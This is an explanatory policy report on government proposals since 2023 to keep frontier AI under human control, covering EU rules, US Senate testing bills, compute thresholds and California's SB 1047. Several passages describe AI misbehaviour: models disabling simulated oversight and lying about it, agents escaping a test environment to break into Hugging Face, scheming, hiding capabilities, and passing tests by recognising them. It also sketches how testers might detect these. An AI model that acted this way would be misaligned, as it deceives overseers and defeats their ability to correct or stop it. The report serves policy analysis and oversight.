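# Government proposals for keeping AI under human control since 2023

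## What governments mean by human control of AI, and the tools they can use

Since 2023, legislatures, presidents and security agencies have proposed many ways to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) under human control. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and agents, AI systems that act through software tools over many steps with little human direction. The European Union and several US states have enacted rules, but the US Congress has not yet passed a general law on frontier models. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading ideas in Congress in early December 2026: federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports, a "kill switch", and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most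 cognitive fields.

### Three meanings of human control

Official texts use "human control" to mean different things: that a person approves a particular decision, that an operator can stop a running system, or that society keeps the power to decide whether anyone builds the system at all. A rule can secure one of these without securing the others.

Approval has the longest history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the "human in the loop" partly to aviation, where a person has to prevent unintended harm, and partly to the debate over autonomous weapons, where a person has to authorise consequential actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from a human on the loop, who watches and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews results in bulk. Approving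 each decision gives the tightest control, but people often cannot work fast enough to do it properly. Under a heavy workload they start to rubber-stamp decisions, and nobody can approve every action of an agent that plans and acts across a long task. The EU's 2024 AI Act partly addresses this problem. Article 14 requires the person overseeing a high-risk system to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, a modest demand that a tired reviewer can meet formally without checking the output carefully.

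People can have the ability to stop an AI system without approving each of its actions. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), large AI companies would have to keep the technical means to halt a model's operation, cut off its users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. A company could meet that standard while its agents took millions of actions that no person saw. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for grading countries' rules, therefore scores approval of critical decisions separately from override or shutdown mechanisms.

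Whether to build a system is more a political question than an engineering one. An open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, said that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the sponsors' summary of a Senate bill to halt new data centres, quotes that line in support. By this standard, a perfectly obedient system could still be out of human control if a few companies had decided on everyone's behalf to build it. By contrast, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu quotes a sponsor of the kill-switch bill who takes the building for granted and speaks of humans keeping "the capability to control the technology we build".

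### Loss of control and misuse

In these proposals, loss of control broadly means that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or operator in a way that people cannot readily correct or stop, though the exact wording varies. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from governments and researchers and found no consensus, even between the two definitions developed through the widest consultation.

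Definitions of loss of control differ mainly on whether control can be regained. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it, covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which might be temporary. If lost control is by definition irrecoverable, an emergency shutdown order comes too late to help, so a law that provides for such orders has to use the looser definition. Stix and colleagues instead propose a scale from "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, through "bounded" loss of control, which they can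 contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, to a "strict" form that is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that their own control weakens. A reviewer who approves whatever an agent proposes is a small example of passive loss. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a similar worry, that human influence could decline through drift and dependency without any single event to mark the loss. Incident reports and shutdown orders are poorly suited to this problem because they respond to specific events.

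Misuse differs from loss of control in that the system does what its user wants, as when a criminal gets a model to help with a cyberattack. The remedies are therefore aimed largely at the user, and include limits on access, account monitoring and criminal law. In loss of control, the system's behaviour is itself the fault, so the remedies fall on whoever builds or runs it. According to a summary by the research institute IISD, the Safety Report treats malicious use as one group of risks and places loss of control among malfunctions. The two can overlap, since a person could deliberately design or instruct an AI system to escape oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts "deliberate design choices" among the causes of active loss of control, and a statute that covers only unintended behaviour could miss such a case.

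Not every error is a loss of control. A chatbot that invents a reference is unreliable, but its user can discard the answer. The Safety Report sets out three conditions for loss of control: the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. In February 2026 it judged that current systems did not meet this standard. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but they could not operate autonomously for long in the real world. That judgement soon became outdated. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) cited the incident as a reason to pass the kill-switch bill within the year.

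### The tools and when they act

The proposals draw on a fairly small set of legal tools, which act at different points in a model's life.

| Tool | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The law forbids anyone to develop or deploy a class of AI systems. | Before development |
| Licence | A developer needs a regulator's permission to train or release a model. | Before training or before release |
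| Pre-deployment testing | The developer or an outside tester measures a model's dangerous capabilities. | Before release |
| Independent audit | An outside body checks whether a developer does what the law or its own safety plan requires. | At intervals, in development and in use |
| Incident reporting | A developer must tell a public authority about specified failures within a set time. | After something goes wrong |
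| Shutdown power | A government may order a company to slow or switch off an AI system or data centre. | While the system is running |

Legislators often combine these tools. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence. It would also pause advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models, which would work much like a licence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would apply at an earlier stage than anything in the table, to the buildings and machines that a developer needs before it can train a model.

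Controls at each stage leave gaps. Testing before release protects the public from a finished product, but the agents that reached Hugging Face did so during a test, before there was any release to block. A shutdown order can fail after release. It works on a system that a company runs on its own computers, but once the company has published the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, anyone with a copy can run it. An order to the original developer does not stop those copies from running.

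### How a compute threshold works

A law aimed at frontier models needs a test for which models it covers. Several governments have chosen a compute threshold, so that a rule applies to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set it ten times higher, at 10^26.

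Developers can estimate the figure with a short sum. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are there to help them work out whether they are covered, and in the annex the European Commission gives this approximation for some large language models:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of words that make up its training text. The factor of six is a rule of thumb. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model.

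Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10^11) on 10 trillion tokens (10^13). The training compute is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is 20% above the European threshold and about an eighth of the American one. If the company triples both the parameters and the tokens, the total rises ninefold to about 1.1 × 10^26, and the model passes the American threshold too.

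The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so the true total for the smaller model could lie between 0.84 and 1.56 × 10^25, on either side of the threshold. Developers may also calculate the total from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The total includes computation spent generating private synthetic training data, even data the developer throws away. It excludes computation spent on safety evaluations and on training a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer passes on to a smaller one.

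Outsiders mostly have to rely on estimates for real models. The figures below come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. The Grok 4 figure comes from a later Epoch AI summary.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Multiple of 10^25 | Multiple of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented model above | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
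| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 5 × 10^26 | about 50 | about 5 |

These numbers are uncertain, though the upward trend is clearer. Epoch AI warns that its Grok 4 figure rests largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that most frontier developers keep their totals private. Epoch's researchers had found 33 models above 10^25 by about the middle of 2025. No known model had crossed the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order when he signed it. The first that Epoch's researchers put above it was Grok-3, in February 2025, and by extrapolation Epoch AI expected around 30 by the start of 2027.

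Training compute is a blunt measure, but Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it tends to rise with capability, is easy to calculate, and can be estimated before training starts, when a regulator still has time to act. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise says that laws rely on compute mainly because it is easy to identify in advance. A direct measure of danger would be better, but it requires a finished model and tests that people trust.

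Training computation predicts a model's capability imperfectly, and capability predicts harm imperfectly, which is why *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls computation "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". Some large models may be harmless and some small ones dangerous. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation each year. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's ability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. They therefore want regulators to use the threshold as a first filter to decide whose models to examine, and then to use tests of the model itself to decide what the developer must do. Since they wrote, newer "reasoning" models have begun to use extra computation while they answer, which a training threshold does not count.

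### What each kind of document can do

A bill binds nobody unless it becomes law. An amendment to a bill becomes law only if the legislature accepts it and then passes the bill with the amendment still in it. An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. It can impose duties on companies only where the constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power, and a later president can revoke it, as President Trump did in January 2025 with Biden's AI order.

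Agency guidance sets out how a public body interprets the law or what it advises. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that ignores them takes a risk. Pledges are weaker still. AP reported that the accord Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary.

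An enacted law binds those it covers until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, though its penalties may take effect later than its duties. For example, the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them with fines only from 2 August 2026.

Each U.S. Congress lasts two years, and the 119th ends in January 2027. Bills it has not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them in the next Congress. The kill-switch bill, which the U.S. House of Representatives recorded as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, is one of many facing this deadline.

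Democrats will take over both chambers of the next Congress after winning the November 2026 elections, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Democrats will be able to choose which bills get hearings and votes, but they can't legislate alone, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster and overriding a Trump veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber.

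## Federal testing before release: US Senate proposals from 2023 to 2025

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is the chamber's most direct attempt to have the government test frontier models before public release. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced it as S. 2938 on 29 September 2025, and it is among the bills due to lapse in January. Developers of the largest models would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and could not release a model while they refused, but the department would have no power to reject a model that did badly.

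### How the programme would work

The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days after enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. It would cover any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, whatever the company's size or revenue. The Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. That requires the president's signature or a vote to override a veto. Elected politicians would keep control of who is covered, but changes would take longer. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, the department could not cover those models until Congress approved a new definition.

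The duties fall on anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for interstate or foreign commerce. They also apply to anyone who takes steps to start a training run, so they can begin before a finished model exists. Each developer must take part in the programme and give the Secretary what he or she requests to run it. The Secretary may request the underlying code, the training data, the model weights, the "interface engine or other implementation", and detailed information about the model's architecture and training.

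A developer who fails in either duty may not deploy the system. To deploy means to release it, sell it or give anyone access to it outside the developer's custody. Publishing an open-source model counts as deployment, but using a system inside the company does not. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill sets no maximum fine and includes no prison terms.

The bill does not make a model's release depend on its test results, though some early coverage made the scheme sound stricter. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described fines for each day that a tool operates "without government clearance". The programme would give each developer a formal report on the risks it found, and the developer could then release the model immediately, whatever the findings. The bill sets no timetable for the tests,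 so it is unclear whether they must finish before release. A cautious company would probably wait anyway, given the size of the fines.

The tests would be standardised and classified. They would have to match or exceed the "jailbreaking" (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) that the department expects in the real world, and the red teams would need to be about as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, the programme would also arrange independent outside assessments and "blind model evaluations", which the senators did not define.

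Much of the bill prepares for later legislation. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary must send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and advice on whether a new agency is necessary. Since the department may take 90 days to start the programme, the first plan could be based on as little as 270 days of testing. The Secretary must update the plan at least once a year. If superintelligence "seems likely to arise", the programme must also develop options for preventing or managing it, and the bill mentions nationalisation as one of them. The programme ends seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it.

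### What a tester would have to measure

The programme's main task is to collect data on how likely a given system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill lists six kinds of incident:

- a loss-of-control scenario;
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another adversary of the United States will weaponise the system;
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
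- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets";
- scheming behaviour;
- an attempt at any of these.

A tester would have to estimate a probability for each, and ruling out rare failures takes many trials. If a model gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure, the tester can conclude only that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that then performed a million comparable tasks a day could still fail as many as 1,000 times daily. Laboratory tests can't measure the fourth item, because the erosion of a labour market happens outside the laboratory. The department would need economic forecasts or data from after release. The bill defines incidents at length to guide the tests, but it doesn't require anyone to report them when they happen.

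A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, deviates from rules its designers or operators set, alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation, operates beyond its intended scope, pursues goals other than those intended, subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms, or "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to ...".

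Only the last of these requires harm, and none depends on whether people can correct or stop the system, which is central to most definitions of loss of control. Read literally, the definition covers a customer-service chatbot that replies in French after its operator told it to use English.

For the first four, a tester could compare the system's behaviour with a written record of its instructions, rules and permissions, and count the departures. The developer would have to supply that record. Goals are harder to test because nobody can observe them directly. The tester would have to infer them from the system's choices in situations where the intended goal and a plausible unintended one lead to different actions. Testing for subversion requires staged situations that give the system a real chance to disable a monitor or avoid a shutdown. Since the bill has no scale of severity, the department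 would also need its own way to keep trivial disobedience from obscuring serious cases.

"Scheming behavior" means an AI system's attempts to deceive its designers or operators, including by "hiding its true capabilities and objectives" or by trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. The senators do not seem to have meant this to include false answers given by mistake. To detect hidden ability, a tester needs an independent estimate of what the system can do. The tester could, for example, compare the system's score when a high score would bring restrictions with its score when the score has no consequences. A large gap would be suspicious, though the tester would still have to rule out ordinary inconsistency.

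The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has three characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them. It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches on broad objectives in open-ended environments. It can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks, which is a lower threshold than the usual meaning of superintelligence because matching people is enough. And it could potentially change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". Testers could assess the first two characteristics by measuring how long a system works without help and comparing its scores with those of skilled people over a wide range of tasks. The third depends on the words "potentially" and "plausibly", so two competent testers could disagree about it on the same evidence. Such a disagreement would matter less under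 this bill than under the later bill to ban superintelligence, because this one does not prohibit it.

### Where the bill came from

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley, who then led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, published a one-page framework for licensing AI companies, archived as AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. To get a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit them. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023), Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by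 the end of that year. S. 2938, which followed two years after the framework, included neither the licence nor the independent body.

The idea of using a compute threshold to decide which models need testing came from a different group of senators. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (AGORA, 2024). It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Developers would notify an oversight body before training and get a licence before release. Licences would be tiered, so that a low-risk model could be released as open source and a riskier one only to vetted customers. The senators left open who should run the scheme, but suggested an interagency committee, the Commerce Department,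 a new agency or the Department of Energy, which they thought had useful experience with high-performance computing and classified information.

Romney turned the framework into a bill on 19 December 2024, with the same three colleagues and Maggie Hassan as cosponsors. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Developers would run an evaluation designed by the office on their own models and send in the results. A new under secretary could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit release if the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks.

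The evaluation would have measured a model's danger by how much it helped a person create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat, compared with what they could do without it. A model that only repeated textbook material would add little. The bill lapsed with the 118th Congress two weeks after its introduction, and AGORA lists it as defunct.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Risks to test | Power over release | Penalty |
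|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Independent oversight body | Left open | Licence | Enforcement by the body and private lawsuits |
| Romney group's framework, April 2024 | Left open | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | Licence in tiers | None given |
| S. 5616, December 2024 | Commerce Department | The same, plus radiological | Under secretary may prohibit release | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model |
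| S. 2938, September 2025 | Department of Energy | Loss of control, scheming, weaponisation, infrastructure, civil and economic harms | Developer must take part; no veto over release | At least $1 million a day |

### From misuse to escape

The concern in the texts shifts from people misusing AI to AI escaping control, though less completely than the table suggests. The 2023 framework covers privacy, civil rights, deepfakes, children and exports to adversaries, but not systems that resist their operators. Its "safety brakes" are notice that AI is making a decision about someone and a right to have a person review that decision.

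In 2024 the concern was misuse. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, quotes Romney on "preventing foreign adversaries and bad actors from misusing advanced AI". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk that advanced AI will escape human control, objected within weeks. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) asked the senators to include the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems, which could cause catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people. The December bill did not adopt this suggestion. Its definition of red-teaming mentioned "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but only those related to weapons or cyber risks, and the bill barred the under secretary from requiring tests for anything else. An official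 who suspected a model of deceiving its developer could have studied this for Congress but could not have required the developer to test for it.

S. 2938 puts loss of control first in its list of incidents and adds scheming, self-replication and automated AI development. It also keeps weaponisation and brings back the civil liberties and labour concerns of 2023. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), the announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office, lists the bill's aims as national security, civil liberties and labour protections, and gives less prominence to loss of control than the bill's definitions do.

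After the attack on Hugging Face, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in a September 2026 letter that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the damage agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

The two groups of senators had no members in common, so the change from 2024 to 2025 may partly reflect the change of authors. The comparison between 2023 and 2025 is better evidence because the same two senators wrote both texts, and the proposals became weaker over that period. The proposal that covered the widest range of dangers also gave the government the least power over release, perhaps because it is easier to agree to study a risk like scheming than to agree on which test results should block a model's release.

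### The case for compulsory testing

Supporters point out that developers know far more about their models than the government does and can choose what to share. The laboratories have testing agreements with the US government, but these are voluntary and a company can leave them. Blumenthal told a hearing that companies could simply choose to stop being "morally bound" by the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge of September 2026, as Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Under S. 2938, a company that withdrew from testing would lose the right to release its model and would owe at least $30 million after a month.

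A coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made a similar argument in a letter to Senate leaders that September. They wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and asked for mandatory independent evaluation and binding safety standards set by the government. S. 2938 would partly meet the first request but hardly meet the second, since it sets no standard that a model must satisfy. The coalition also wanted models examined before companies deploy them internally. The bill's ban on release would not cover internal deployment, although its duty to share information might.

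The sponsors' own main argument seems to be that Congress does not know how often frontier models scheme or evade their constraints, so any limits it set in law now could be the wrong ones. Nextgov quoted Hawley as saying that testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks". On this view, the lack of a veto is deliberate because the first few years are for gathering evidence.

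### Objections and replies

The trade blog Chemical Facility Security News, in its *Review* (2025), accepted that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate developers. But it argued that demanding information under threat of fines amounts to regulation in practice, and that formal regulation would surely follow. The prediction is reasonable, since the bill instructs the Secretary to recommend licensing requirements. But the sponsors openly state in the bill that the programme exists so that regulatory decisions rest on "empirical testing", and Congress would have to pass another law to create any licence.

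House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with overly burdensome AI rules, and Trump has dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Solender reported both remarks, which were about federal regulation in general. A more specific problem with S. 2938 is delay, because the bill sets no deadline for testing. If the department had a queue of models, a developer could not know when it might safely release one. S. 5616 was better on this point. It required the review to end within 90 days and the developer to be told the result within five more. An appeal to the Secretary of Commerce could take another 90 days, so a company that won on appeal could wait 185 days in all.

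Hawley and Blumenthal reply that the more serious delay is in Congress. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", they wrote in their September letter. That is a reason to have tests, but it doesn't resolve a company's uncertainty about how long they will take. Copying the deadline from the 2024 bill would partly fix that problem.

The Secretary could ask for a company's weights and training data, which are among its most valuable property, and the bill has no clause protecting them. But the tests would be classified, and the federal Trade Secrets Act already makes it a crime for officials to disclose such material without authority. Theft is probably a greater danger than disclosure by officials, because if several developers had to give their weights to one department, a spy or hacker could look for all of them in one place.

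Other sponsors have dealt with this more carefully. S. 5616 required procedures to protect proprietary information and set cybersecurity standards for developers. A House bill on nuclear risks would also have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for seven years, but it would protect trade secrets and cover only companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. Hawley's office says the handover under S. 2938 would "ensure real transparency". That is unlikely to reassure companies, and the bill could instead let the department test models on the developer's own computers with little loss.

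S. 2938 gives the Department of Energy no new money. The 2024 bill authorised $50 million and let its office hire up to 50 people outside normal civil service rules. The department has national laboratories, supercomputers and long experience of handling nuclear secrets. These make it well suited to testing whether a model can help build a weapon, but its advantage in testing for loss of control is less obvious.

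An aide to Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee made a similar distinction in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The aide said tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while a third-party tester might know more about agents that deceive their operators and escape their test environments. Hawley and Blumenthal allowed for outside testers "to the extent feasible" and told the Secretary to advise Congress on funding in the 360-day plan. By then the department would have had to pay for most of a year's tests from its existing budget.

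A model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave well in the test and differently in use. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that models had become more likely to make this distinction. This would make test results less accurate for most of the dangers in S. 2938. It could make tests for scheming worthless, because the models most prone to scheming would also be the most likely to pass. AP quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, on a related difficulty: as models grow more powerful, "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

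The sponsors' "blind model evaluations" might help if the phrase means that the model is given no sign that it is being tested, but it could equally mean that the testers aren't told whose model they have. The access to weights and training data that the bill would give testers is probably more useful, since they could examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers and check whether it had been trained on examples of similar tests. The possibility that a model will deceive its testers is a good reason to doubt a certificate of safety, which S. 2938 would not issue. It is a weaker reason to stop looking for failures, because testers may still catch some of the deception.

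### Where the bill stands

S. 2938 has not become law. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, lists its latest action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. A year later, its sponsors were still asking for a vote.

By then Republican leaders were negotiating a different proposal. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing imposing a "duty of care" on AI developers and letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test products. They were also considering whether the government could block a dangerous release, subject to challenge in federal court. That power would have gone further than S. 2938. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety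 talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

The idea of federal testing has better prospects than the bill. In October 2026, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles for regulating frontier models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, would set standards for the models, and government and outside testers would check them continuously. Roll Call noted that Cantwell could return as the committee's chair if Democrats win a majority. Her position has hardened since earlier in the year, when she cosponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards. Her principles include loss of control among the risks to address, but they are not yet a bill, and her staff have not settled the penalties.

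Cruz, the committee's current chairman, told reporters he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Hawley has focused more on liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he plans a bill to make companies pay for harm when they design agents recklessly. Under that approach, companies would do their own testing, and courts would decide whether they had been reckless.

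## US state laws on the largest AI developers, from California's vetoed SB 1047 to audits in Illinois

While Congress debated federal testing, three states enacted laws on frontier AI developers. California's took effect in January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three draw heavily on a stricter bill that was vetoed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), sponsored by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to be able to switch off their models, barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and required them to hire outside auditors every year. The enacted laws mainly require companies to publish their own safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents.

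### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 would have covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations and the computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The cost test would have kept smaller companies out as computing became cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations by regulation, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. That would have been much quicker than passing an act of Congress, which S. 2938 would require for the same change. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) would itself have counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

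A developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly before it began training. The California Legislature defined this as stopping the training run, the model and all its derivatives, as long as the developer controlled them. The developer had to write down the conditions under which it would order a shutdown and consider whether a sudden stop could disrupt critical infrastructure. No state official could order a shutdown directly, but the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction.

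The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer's training or use of a model, which would have helped if the developer was unwilling or unable to act. A cluster counted as large if, among other things, it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days.

The safety and security protocol was a written plan for managing a model's risks. It had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous capabilities, including any that someone might add later by modifying the model, and be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer would publish a redacted copy and let the Attorney General see the full one. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance each year.

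SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, so they would not have been automatically liable if a model did harm. A developer could not have released a model, or used it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; or harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted.

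In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, how it compared with rival developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor would be conclusive. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computation cost $200 million, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also claim damages.

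### The veto and the argument over open weights

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. An override needs two thirds of each house, which in the Assembly is 54 votes, six more than the bill had received there.

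In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected most strongly to how the bill determined which models it covered. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have considered whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and he wanted rules based on evidence of how AI capabilities were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act.

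His point about small models is fair, but it is a reason to cover more models, which is hard to reconcile with his other worry that the bill would curtail innovation. Exactly a year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold. His point about settings is stronger for some harms than for others. Whether an AI system screens job applicants or writes advertisements matters a great deal for discrimination, but a regulator worried that a model could help someone make a biological weapon learns very little from the setting in which it is used.

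Companies that publish their model weights had a particular reason to oppose the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents, which feared the bill would harm innovation, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. Meta released the weights of its most capable models, so it could not stop others from training the safeguards away. Critics therefore argued that an open developer could be sure of meeting a duty to guard against harm from modified copies only by not publishing its weights. The universities and small firms that build on free models would then lose access to them, although the bill placed no direct duties on these users.

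The bill's text addressed part of this objection. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that companies would have had to be able to turn off only the models they directly controlled, so publishing weights would not have breached the shutdown duty. Developers would not have been responsible for information an ordinary person could find elsewhere, or for harm their model had not materially contributed to. The threshold was also well above the open models of the time, including Meta's Llama 3.1-405B.

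The duty of care before release still applied to open models, and it would probably have meant keeping the weights private if a model could really help someone build a weapon. Supporters could reply that this was the purpose of the bill. The rule on modified copies, however, was poorly drafted and looks like a mistake. The final text treated a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap modifications that worried people most.

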